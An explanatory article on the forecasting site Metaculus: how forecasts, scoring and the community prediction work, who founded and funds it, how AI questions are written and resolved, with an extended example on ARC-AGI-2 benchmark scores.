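# How Metaculus produces forecasts about AI

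## What Metaculus is and how people forecast on it

Metaculus is a website where people state probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy once the outcome is clear. It opened in 2015 and covers science, technology, health and geopolitics, with artificial intelligence as one of its main subjects. People who write about AI often quote its forecasts, especially about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person.

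The site also combines the forecasts on each question into a single figure, the community prediction. When a journalist reports that Metaculus gives something a 40% chance, that figure is usually the community prediction.

### One question from opening to score

In its FAQ, Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters, Alex, Bailey and Cedar, and one yes-or-no question that stays open for five days. Metaculus doesn't specify the question, so suppose it is whether a particular company's AI model will be first on a public leaderboard at noon on Saturday.

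Bailey finds the question on Monday morning. The page has a background section for context and a set of resolution criteria, the written rules that alone decide the outcome. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and a careful forecaster reads them that way, checking which leaderboard the question uses, which time zone applies (UTC unless the text names another), and what happens if two models tie. Someone who skips them can correctly predict what happens and still get a bad score. Bailey thinks the company has a somewhat better than even chance, so she drags a slider to 60% and clicks "Predict". Metaculus limits the slider to values between 0.1% and 99.9%, so she can't claim certainty.

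At this point she may not be able to see what others have forecast. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, because the first forecasts could anchor later ones. In the example, the community prediction is 70% on the first day, halfway between her 60% and Alex's 80%. On Tuesday Cedar forecasts 20%, and the community prediction falls to 60%.

Bailey can change her forecast as often as she likes until the question closes. If she hasn't changed her mind, she can reaffirm, which records the same forecast again. She can also withdraw, as she does in the example at the end of Wednesday. The community prediction then drops to 50%, the midpoint between the two remaining forecasts, even though nothing has happened in the world to change it. One departure hardly changes the prediction when there are hundreds of forecasters, but when there are few, a jump may mean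 only that someone has withdrawn.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. For a question that runs twenty years, as some AI questions do, that is two years. Metaculus sends a reminder before the forecast expires, and forecasters can change the percentage in their settings.

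On Saturday an administrator looks at the leaderboard and resolves the question as Yes, which only Metaculus's administrators can do. Bailey receives a baseline score of +15, which compares her with someone who gives every outcome the same probability, and a peer score of +10, which compares her with the other forecasters. She neither gains nor loses points for Thursday and Friday, when she had no active forecast. Alex, who stayed at 80% for all five days, gets a baseline score of +70 and a peer score of +96. Cedar's peer score is −106.

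If the leaderboard had gone offline and nobody had recorded Saturday's ranking, the administrator might have resolved the question as Ambiguous, because nobody could establish what had happened. If the site had split its ranking into two lists, so that "first" no longer had a clear meaning, the administrator would probably have resolved it as Annulled, because the facts would be clear but the question wouldn't provide a way to choose an answer. Nobody gets a score in either case.

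Every question has an open date, a close date and a resolution date. Forecasting starts on the open date. The question's authors can rewrite it before then, but Metaculus strongly discourages later changes because people have already forecast on it. After the close date, forecasters cannot enter or update forecasts. The resolution date is when the outcome should be known. It is often a guess, and it tells administrators when to start checking. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2031 and it happens in 2027, the administrator can move the closing time back to a point before the outcome was certain. Metaculus then scores forecasts only up to that point.

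### The types of question

The leaderboard question is binary, meaning it resolves as Yes or No. A real binary question about AI was whether a breakthrough in predicting protein structure would come by 2031. Metaculus later listed this question among its successes because forecasters had anticipated the breakthrough before DeepMind's AlphaFold program achieved it.

A multiple-choice question lists several outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, such as "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?" The forecaster gives each option a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Forecasters can click a button to adjust their numbers to that total.

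Numeric questions ask for a quantity. One asks how many months will pass between the first "weak" AGI, a less demanding version of AGI, and the first superintelligent AI. Discrete questions also ask for a quantity, but the possible answers are separate values, such as the number of models a company will release in a year. Date questions ask when something will happen, and the most quoted forecasts of AGI's arrival come from them.

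A question group puts several related questions on one page. It might ask for the best score on an AI benchmark at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, which makes it easy to give wider ranges for the later years. Metaculus scores each subquestion separately, and forecasters can skip some of them. If the subquestions are mutually exclusive outcomes, the community's probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 100%, unlike those on a multiple-choice question.

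In early 2023, Metaculus launched conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate how likely one event is depending on whether another happens. Each pair joins two existing binary questions, a parent and a child. In Metaculus's example, the parent is "Will it rain today?" and the child is "Will it rain tomorrow?" The forecaster gives one probability for rain tomorrow if it rains today, and another for rain tomorrow if it doesn't. If it does rain today, the second forecast is Annulled, and the first resolves the next day like any binary question. Someone who uses a pair to judge how much an AI law would change the odds of some accident is therefore relying on the difference between two probabilities, at most one of which can be checked against what happens.

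### Drawing a distribution

When a question asks for a number or a date, the forecaster spreads 100% over a range of possible answers instead of giving a single probability. They do this by shaping a curve, where the area under the curve between two points is the probability that the answer will fall between them. A square slider moves the peak, and round ones change the shape. Below the sliders, a table lists the forecaster's median (the value with half the probability on either side), the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the same figures for the community prediction. The score depends on the height of the curve at the value that turns out to be correct.

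A curve with one peak can misrepresent what a forecaster believes about AI. Suppose she thinks AGI will arrive around 2030 if present methods are enough and around 2044 if they aren't, and she considers the two cases equally likely. She can add a second curve (the interface allows up to five) and give each half the weight. If the curves are equally wide, her median is 2037. If they are also narrow, she thinks AGI is rather unlikely to arrive in 2037, but someone who sees only her median won't know that.

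Each end of the range on the screen is either closed or open. A closed bound rules out any answer beyond it, which suits a vote share that can't go below 0% or above 100%. An open bound lets the forecaster put some probability outside the range, and lets the question resolve there. Metaculus once asked when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range that ended on March 29, 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date. Open upper bounds matter a good deal for AI dates, because a forecaster who expects the event very late, or never, has to put that probability past the end of the range, where the interface records only the total and not how it is spread.

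### Forecasts without a price

People call Metaculus "reputation-based". Forecasters don't buy or sell anything to make a forecast. They earn a public record of scores, medals if they place well, and in some tournaments a share of a cash prize. Metaculus (2026) is offering $5,000 in its autumn cup, which runs from August 28 to January 1.

It is debatable whether this gives forecasters a reputation. Scott Alexander complained in *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that he had never heard anyone mention their Metaculus score in conversation, though he admitted that the system somehow works. A good record can lead to paid work. Metaculus recruits its paid Pro Forecasters mainly from the top of its leaderboards, and its then chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, reported in 2023 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had hired a Metaculus forecaster with over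 11,000 public predictions to work on disease modelling.

Metaculus asks forecasters what will happen and later checks their answers against the outcome. An opinion poll asks about attitudes, such as how worried people are about the environment, so its questions have no right answer. Metaculus forecasters are also volunteers who choose which questions to answer, so the community prediction doesn't measure what the public or AI researchers believe.

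Metaculus differs from a prediction market in that forecasters can't give their views more weight by staking more on them. On a market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents means roughly a 30% chance. A trader who believes the true chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The surer or richer she is, the further she can push it. On Metaculus, the same person enters 50%, and her forecast is combined with everyone else's. If she is right, she earns a better score, whether or not her forecast moved the displayed number.

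Nobody can profit by correcting a wrong number on Metaculus, so an unchanged forecast is weaker evidence than an unchanged market price. If a heavily traded price doesn't change after a piece of news, people with money at stake have probably looked at the news and seen no profitable trade. If the Metaculus date for AGI doesn't change after a new model is released, forecasters may have considered the model and decided not to update, or most of them may not have returned to the page.

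Readers who treat Metaculus as a market can be puzzled when its forecasts seem inconsistent. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* subtracts the community's date for weak AGI from its date for a stronger version and gets a gap of around 57 months. A question that asked directly about such a gap stood at 25.82 months. The post calls these questions "markets" and the forecasters "traders". Some of the mismatch could be legitimate, since the definitions may differ and the median of a difference need not equal the difference of two medians. But on Metaculus a mismatch can last until forecasters change their predictions, whereas traders in a real market would have a reason to look for it and bet until it closed.

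This advantage of markets shrinks for questions about the distant future, as many AI questions are, and those questions may have no well-traded price to prefer to a Metaculus forecast. A trader who corrects a price for 2040 has to tie up money until 2040. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) reports that the broker Interactive Brokers pays interest on such positions, but so little that a trader needs an edge of about 20% over ten years to match ordinary investments. A Kalshi market resolving in 2030 had attracted only a few thousand dollars. Alexander found the same problem on Manifold, a play-money market, where a wrestler with no political experience had a 9% chance of becoming US president. Staking a newcomer's entire allowance of 1,000 against him would have lowered that only to 2%, for a profit of 35 after two and a half years. Alexander thought Metaculus would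 get this question right, since forecasters there don't tie up any money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that many people have made Metaculus forecasts for 2100 and beyond.

In early 2023, Dempsey replied to the comparison by saying that prediction markets and Metaculus serve different purposes. Traders want profit, and if the stakes are large enough, they have a reason to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it. Metaculus rewards accuracy across many forecasts, and she described the work there as mostly cooperative. She also cited research in which asking people for probabilities produced better forecasts than having them bet.

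*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an experiment by Pavel Atanasov, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities on 261 geopolitical events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than the market when people worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then recalibrated the result. The lead was largest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasts about AI. Metaculus now uses only some of these methods. Its community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, but Metaculus retired the version weighted by track record in 2024, and ordinary forecasters don't work in assigned teams.

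In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues had the same people trade in a market and state probabilities. Combining the stated probabilities with the market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the participants knew things that the prices didn't reflect.

Direct comparisons involving Metaculus itself are scarcer. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* covers 64 binary questions that appeared on both sites, and Metaculus did better on 48 of them. The author worked for Metaculus, hadn't picked the questions at random, and noted that Metaculus had many more forecasters on them. Metaculus's forecasts also tended to update faster, though a commenter replied that a well-traded market should update much faster than Metaculus, often within minutes.

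*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract of a far larger study, which covered about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events forecast at 20% happened about 20% of the time, and the same was true of other probabilities. This broad pattern held across the platforms, with some systematic errors in highly consequential areas. The study could only use resolved questions, so it excludes every question about the date of AGI that is still open.

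## Who founded, funds and runs Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus. They launched it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Metaculus sometimes gives the year as 2016. According to its FAQ, the name comes from the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

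### What the founders wanted

In 2014 Aguirre had also founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and a few others. FLI is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe and now concentrates on AI. Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that he started Metaculus alongside FLI because anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what is likely to happen and how their own actions might change it. He also wanted a way to find people who are good at predicting. He intended Metaculus to help FLI and anyone else who had to plan ahead.

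Aguirre (2016) set out the argument in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, published on FLI's website soon after the launch. He imagined a scientist asking an expert how likely some catastrophe is. The expert says it isn't very likely, and gives the same answer when the scientist suggests 0.0001%, 1% and 10%. That answer doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe, or whether to worry more about nuclear war, an engineered virus or a superintelligent AI.

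Small probabilities are hard to estimate directly, so Aguirre proposed breaking them up into easier questions. For nuclear war, one could ask whether ethnic Russians will hold large protests in Estonia, whether NATO would then send more troops, whether demonstrators would die, and whether fighting would follow. Together, the answers give a rough probability for one path to war. Enough such chains would form a map of possible futures, with many errors and gaps, but better than no map. To build it, Aguirre wanted many people with different knowledge, a way to identify the best predictors among them, and a system to combine and correct their forecasts.

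In an early interview, Ronson's *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, he gave an example of how people might use the results. If AI was a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, society should spend about a tenth as much on it. So AI was one of the reasons for the site from the beginning, along with nuclear war and pandemics.

By 2025 Aguirre thought the forecasts themselves had been of surprisingly little use to FLI. He told Filan that once a question is precise, hardly any decision depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%. He had gained more from working out exactly what he wanted to know and from seeing who predicts well. But he thinks some people left Ukraine because Metaculus gave a higher probability of war there than most people did. He also thinks it makes quite a big difference to AI safety work whether the Metaculus date for AGI is 2030 or 2035, though forecasts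 like that are among the slowest to check.

### Management and legal form

Wainwright was chief technology officer until August 2021 and then joined OpenAI, according to The Org's page *Carroll Wainwright*. By then the founders had begun to hand over the daily work. In 2019 they recruited Gaia Dempsey, an augmented-reality entrepreneur, according to the podcast Global Guessing. She started as an adviser, then led a project on the pandemic, and then became chief executive. When Metaculus announced her appointment, one of the founders stayed on as board president. By this stage the site had a full-time chief executive, analysts, question writers and more than 10,000 users, according to Laughlin's blog post *Metaculus*.

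Under Dempsey, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a change it announced in September 2022 (Metaculus 2022). This is a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose, which its directors must weigh along with the shareholders' interests. Metaculus's charter commits it to helping the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers grow and learn, informing the decisions of people and organisations that serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts that matter to it. The company must report on these commitments every year. The commitments are broad, and none of them sets a standard of accuracy or stops Metaculus from selling private forecasts.

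Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024 and still runs the company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he was previously president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed software that helps under-resourced communities communicate with the officials who serve them. Before that he founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers.

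His first large project was to publish the site's code. In the announcement, Turan (2024) wrote that the staff had already discussed this but worried about security, about how hard the code was to work with, and about forecasters finding tricks to raise their scores. By June 2024 a new scoring system had run for some time without trouble, and he judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project* explains that the programmers rewrote the site first because the old code dated from the launch. Metaculus released the new version later in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and reuse it.

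One commenter on the announcement, from QURI, a small forecasting software group, liked the decision but doubted that many outsiders could get such a large program running. Metaculus reported in its review of 2024 that a third of its code contributors now came from outside and that a dozen organisations had forked the code (made their own copy to develop). Some of those copies may never have been used, so the commenter may still be right.

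Programmers can now inspect the code to see how Metaculus calculates scores and combines forecasts, which helps people who rely on those forecasts even if nobody else ever runs the program. The code doesn't show why a moderator accepted one question and rejected another, or whether an administrator resolved a question correctly.

### Grants

Most of Metaculus's publicly known grant money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises the foundation Good Ventures and gives large sums to work on AI risk. Its funding began in July 2019 with a $100,000 contract to forecast the future of machine learning. Open Philanthropy listed the contract under potential risks from advanced AI, and an outside adviser, Carl Shulman, recommended it. In 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects useful to the effective altruism movement, gave $300,000. By August 2022, according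 to the EA Forum, Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

Nearly all of that $5.6 million came from a single grant. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) records $5.5 million, awarded in May 2022, to improve the platform and the company's services. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to give it, its grantees and others better tools for planning, including for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. In her letter about that year, Dempsey called the money Metaculus's core funding.

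In October 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for a Metaculus tournament with $20,000 in prizes. Forecasters predicted global statistics 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Metaculus planned to award prizes for accuracy on the one- and three-year forecasts, and for good analysis on the longer ones, which would take too long to score. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

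Open Philanthropy gave another $3 million in April 2023, hoping for more accurate forecasts in fields it works on, such as AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* describes a $2.75 million grant for much the same purpose and mentions the site's strong track record. Open Philanthropy gave a further $532,400 for comparisons between language models and human forecasters, according to its *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*.

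Open Philanthropy lists five awards totaling about $11.9 million, compared with roughly $320,000 from the other two funders. About 95% of Open Philanthropy's money was for the platform as a whole, so it also paid for questions about elections and epidemics. But Open Philanthropy cited AI among its reasons for all three platform grants.

Open Philanthropy made the last of those platform grants in 2024 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In February 2026, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. If Metaculus applies for another large grant, it may therefore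 have to compete with other AI projects and show what it contributes to work on AI.

The same change has affected other groups. When QURI went into maintenance mode, one of its members observed that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had both closed fairly quickly, and that most funders in effective altruism now focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk.

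Some effective altruists want their movement to stop funding forecasting altogether. The 2026 post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that the movement has spent about $100 million on forecasting and names Metaculus among the groups that receive millions a year. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money market Manifold, sees little evidence that the money has improved any important decision. He explains the funding by saying that forecasting has become part of the movement's culture, because it is fun and lets people feel that they are improving the world's reasoning. Aguirre's remark about FLI gives this criticism some support, since he founded Metaculus partly to help FLI.

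The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which also depends on such grants, replied that forecasts do affect decisions, though many of the details are confidential. Several of the public examples concerned AI, such as people choosing careers based on when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Another commenter objected that the reply contained little besides arguments about AI. On that view, funders should treat forecasting as a branch of AI safety and compare it with the other AI safety work they could fund.

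### Income from services

Metaculus also sells services. As of autumn 2026, its site advertises three main ones: sponsored tournaments, private instances and Pro Forecasters. When Turan announced the open-source release, he warned that the company might keep some products proprietary because it also wanted commercial revenue.

In a sponsored tournament, a client describes a problem and Metaculus turns it into questions for the public to forecast. Metaculus names the investment firm Bridgewater and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as clients. Bridgewater used its contests to look for talent. According to Metaculus, the first led to several job offers, and over 17,000 people from more than 100 countries registered for the second, which had $25,000 in prizes.

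Metaculus offers organisations private copies of its platform, called private instances, to combine the knowledge of their own staff. Clients can instead pay for a team of experienced forecasters, called Pros. Eight Pros forecast respiratory diseases for the CDC in the 2024–25 season, and Metaculus sent their insights to the agency and published them. More recently, Metaculus has offered to test clients' language models and forecasting bots.

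It is hard to judge how much these services reduce the company's dependence on grants, because outsiders can add up the grants but have no sales figures to compare them with. Unlike an American charity, a private for-profit company doesn't have to file public accounts, even if it is a public benefit corporation. The $25,000 went to the winners of Bridgewater's contest, so it doesn't show how much Bridgewater paid Metaculus.

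### How AI became a main subject

The founders were also worried about nuclear war and pandemics, so their interest in AI doesn't fully explain its place on the site. But the first Open Philanthropy money was for machine learning, and Laughlin's post mentions a $50,000 tournament on AI. In the 2022 announcement, Dempsey listed biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as the company's four main areas, then spent the rest of the post on a new AI team. She had promoted Lawrence Phillips, a machine learning engineer, to lead it, and was hiring two analysts and another engineer. Metaculus advertised the jobs as a chance to model and forecast "an enormous set of questions" about the course of AI, and to share the findings with decision makers.

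Anyone with an account can also propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals, and Metaculus says in its FAQ that it gives priority to science, technology, effective altruism, artificial intelligence, health and geopolitics. Proposals on other subjects may have to wait, so a good AI question is likely to appear sooner than an equally good one about football. This gives people who come for AI more questions to forecast.

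### Do the people behind Metaculus think alike about AI?

In early 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and Aguirre was still arguing for a pause on AGI when he spoke to Filan. In May 2023 Metaculus and FLI jointly published forecasts on AI risk and policy from a workshop, according to a listing on the EA Forum. Metaculus has also supplied forecasts to Verity, a news platform founded by Tegmark, which used them to hold public figures to their predictions. Turan has discussed on the podcast Consistently Candid how forecasting could help humanity coordinate on reducing existential risks, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor. Metaculus's main funder funds work to reduce AI risk, and Metaculus has looked for staff on the EA Forum.

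They don't necessarily agree on everything. Wainwright went to work for a company that is trying to build AGI, and less than two years later Aguirre's institute called for a pause. People can also worry about AGI without expecting it by a particular date. Still, someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to worry about it and to spend free time forecasting it than someone who thinks it is a century away. The site could therefore unintentionally attract too many people who expect it early.

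Averaging wouldn't correct a bias that most forecasters share. A crowd does better than its members when their mistakes differ and partly cancel out, and Metaculus's FAQ adds the condition that the whole group mustn't be biased in the same way. If most forecasters read the same few writers on AI, a thousand forecasts may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones would.

Aguirre responds to doubts of this kind by saying that Metaculus scores its forecasts. He told Ronson that report writers can get different results by changing their assumptions, and that readers twist predictions to suit their politics. On Metaculus, people can compare each forecast with what happened and eventually learn whether events that the site rates at 90% happen nine times in ten. A forecaster who always expects AI milestones too early will lose points, whatever her motives. Funders who use the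 forecasts for planning also have a reason to want them to be accurate.

This is a good reply for questions that have resolved. It is weaker for AI than for the site as a whole, because a good average can hide poor results on some questions, as it did in the study of about one million resolved questions. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, an analysis of the site's accuracy, suggested that a bias specific to AI might explain why Metaculus had done worse on AI than on other subjects. AI may also be harder to predict.

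In his reply to the critic of forecasting grants, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that most forecasters so far seem to have substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities. This is limited evidence that a shared worry about AI is not distorting the forecasts, since such a worry would probably lead forecasters to expect developments too soon. He was writing about forecasters in general, and he considered the evidence on adoption, social effects and risk less clear. A common outlook would probably matter more on those subjects.

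Scores also don't measure bias in the choice of questions. If the site had fifty questions about AI disasters and five about AI's benefits, a visitor would get a one-sided picture even if every forecast were accurate.

Aguirre told Filan that Metaculus rarely surprises him. He could think of very few cases where he had put something at about 90% and the site's forecast was 10%. He and the forecasters might agree because they are all good at predicting, or because they share the same assumptions. Scores can help distinguish these explanations on short-term questions, but nobody can yet score the forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

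## How a question about AI is written and approved

Anyone with a Metaculus account can propose a question about AI, and the staff write many themselves. A proposal starts as a draft and becomes pending when its author submits it. Once approved, it becomes upcoming and then opens for forecasting. The author has the most control over the wording at the draft stage and can no longer change it by the time forecasting opens.

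### From draft to open question

A user who wants to know whether AI will soon reason better than people starts by drafting a question. While it is a draft, only she, the people she invites and Metaculus's administrators can edit it. After she submits it, the moderators can edit it too. According to Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the moderators are volunteers whom the community elects, and they typically approve suitable questions within a week or two. Metaculus treats every submission as a suggestion, so the moderators may ask her for revisions or rewrite parts themselves. If she worries about having her name on an altered text, she can ask to see it before launch or to remain anonymous.

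Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. For AI, this favours questions about numbers that someone else will publish, so a user who wants to know about reasoning may well end up asking about a test score. An administrator can read a leaderboard in a minute, but running a full set of tests on a new model could take days.

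When the question becomes "upcoming," the public can see it for the first time. Readers can point out problems, and moderators and administrators can still fix them, but the author can't.

After the question opens, only administrators can edit it, and they rarely change its terms. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will reach 90% on a reasoning test, and someone gives it an 80% chance because she expects a company to announce such a score. If an administrator then adds that only independently verified scores count, her forecast no longer matches the question, and she may lose points. Administrators do sometimes clarify an open question, and they can annul one that proves unworkable.

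### Which parts decide the outcome

A question is resolved by its resolution criteria and fine print, where authors put details that would clutter the main text. The background section gives about 100 words or more of context, and a mistake in it normally doesn't affect the resolution. For some older questions, administrators may need the background to work out what the criteria mean, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

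The title is the part of a question that appears in lists of questions and in news stories, but it doesn't decide the outcome. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* therefore has moderators check that the title doesn't claim more or less than the criteria.

The resolution date in the site's settings is only a guide, so if an event has to happen by a certain day, the question's text must give the full date. Someone who reads "in the next 100 years" ten years later may not know when the period began.

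Moderators also check what will happen if a source fails. An author who writes "according to the leaderboard" may want to know what the leaderboard shows or how well the model actually did. Metaculus assumes that she wants the true answer unless she stresses otherwise, and it encourages her to name a fallback. Metaculus' *Question Template*, an older form for authors, had separate entries for a primary and a secondary source.

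### Sources, deadlines and harmful acts

Metaculus defines some common phrases so that question writers don't have to. A "credible source" can be a journalistic or academic article, information from an authority with specific knowledge of the subject, or another source if most of the evidence suggests that its information is correct. In every case, there must be no significant controversy about the facts. Unsourced claims in blogs and social media posts generally don't count. A laboratory's official report of a test result might qualify because the laboratory ran the test, but an employee's unsourced post about it probably wouldn't. Even the official report might not be enough if other researchers seriously disputed the result.

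"Before 2027" means before midnight UTC at the start of January 1, 2027. In San Francisco that is 4 p.m. on December 31, so a company there that announces a result at 5 p.m. is too late. "Before June 30" excludes June 30 itself. Metaculus used to define what "by" a date meant, but now tells authors to write "before" because it is clearer.

Metaculus normally won't accept a question if a forecaster who wanted to make her prediction come true would have to do something illegal or harmful. For example, "Will someone steal a leading AI model this year?" would be a problem, because a forecaster could make the answer Yes by stealing one. Moderators can make exceptions when a forecast is clearly of wide public interest.

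Metaculus rejects questions about the deaths of particular people, but it allows questions about deaths in general. For example, in October 2026 it gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Moderators must also consider whether a question could spread dangerous information or whether the forecast itself could influence the event.

### Turning "intelligence" into something checkable

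Metaculus tells authors to test a question by asking whether a clairvoyant who can see the future could say definitively if the event happened. The test comes from Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher. The guidelines include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that is hard to settle this way. The clairvoyant could watch everything the system did and still not know what counts as a goal.

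She would have the same trouble with "Will AI be more intelligent than people by 2030?", so the question's author has to replace intelligence with something observable. The replacement can be clear and still reveal too little about what the author cares about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such questions misaligned, but accepts a substitute that reveals enough.

One substitute is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that produces a score. Administrators can usually look up the score, but people disagree about what it means. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think the benchmarks reveal little about it.

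Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, for example, test whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the competition's private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. When several systems score above 90%, the benchmark can't distinguish them well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announces that 2026 is the benchmark's last year in the official contest.

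New versions of a benchmark can also make a question ambiguous. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) opened in October 2024, and its title calls the benchmark only "ARC". ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later. Someone who forecast in 2024 almost certainly didn't have either in mind, but a newcomer might assume that the question is about the latest version.

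An author can instead ask about something a company does, such as releasing a model or ordering chips. That gives administrators an event to check for, but it may reveal more about the company's choices than about the technology. Metaculus had a question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved as No, and would have resolved the same way if OpenAI had built AGI but decided not to call it that. Metaculus generally discourages questions that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure often choose vague language.

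Product names also cause problems. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* has results for several reasoning variants of a single model, so anyone writing a question about "DeepSeek V4" would have to specify which variants count. A company could also rename an existing model to meet a deadline, which would make the answer Yes even though nothing about AI had changed. This would be one of the "trivial pathways" that *Best practices for question writing* lists as a failure.

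To capture general intelligence more closely, question authors can require one system to have several abilities, as in Metaculus's two questions on when general AI will arrive. This stops a system that is good at a single test from settling the question. But the date then depends on the hardest ability, or on one that nobody gets round to testing. The titles of both questions also require the system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a question can stay open if a laboratory keeps its best model secret, however capable that model is.

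### The highest score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles that are relatively easy for people but used to be very hard for AI systems. When ARC Prize (2025) released it, the organisation reported that at least two people had solved each task. In October 2026, Metaculus had forecasts from 755 people on the question "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?" Their median forecast was 96.5%, with half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%.

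The answer depends on what "highest score achieved" means in the title. Almost everyone would assume it excludes people, who have collectively scored 100%, though the words literally include them. It is less obvious which AI scores count.

At the end of 2025, there were two very different candidate scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 24% as the top score on the private puzzles in that year's competition. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public ones. Poetiq also used a commercial OpenAI model at just under $8 per task, whereas competition entries run offline on limited hardware, as *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes. A question author who wanted to compare companies would also have to decide whether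 to credit the 75% to Poetiq or to OpenAI.

The choice still mattered in December 2026. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses a semi-private set of puzzles, and the winner scored 91.25% on the private set. If only the competition counted, even 91.25% would be below the range where forecasters had put half their probability. They must have been either thinking of scores from outside the competition or expecting too much of the entrants.

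A question about ARC-AGI scores must also specify whether unverified scores count. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* links to separate verified, community and competition rankings, and the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* says that ARC Prize checks community entries only in extraordinary cases. If the criteria don't cover unverified scores and someone posts a score of 99% on the community leaderboard on December 30, an administrator can't resolve the question confidently.

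The test set-up can matter too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special set-up, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and names both the set of tasks and the software used to run the model. A question's author could copy that format.

A narrower question avoids most of these problems. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) specifies the competition's public leaderboard on August 31, 2025. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), from another forecasting site, even names the leaderboard column that decides the answer. But a question limited to the competition excludes results like Poetiq's, which came from a stronger model run without the competition's hardware limits.

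Manifold's question *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* needed clarifying after it opened. In February 2026, a Google model scored 84.6%, and later that month the question's creator explained what counted as a "model". A model could use general-purpose software around it, but not software built specially for ARC.

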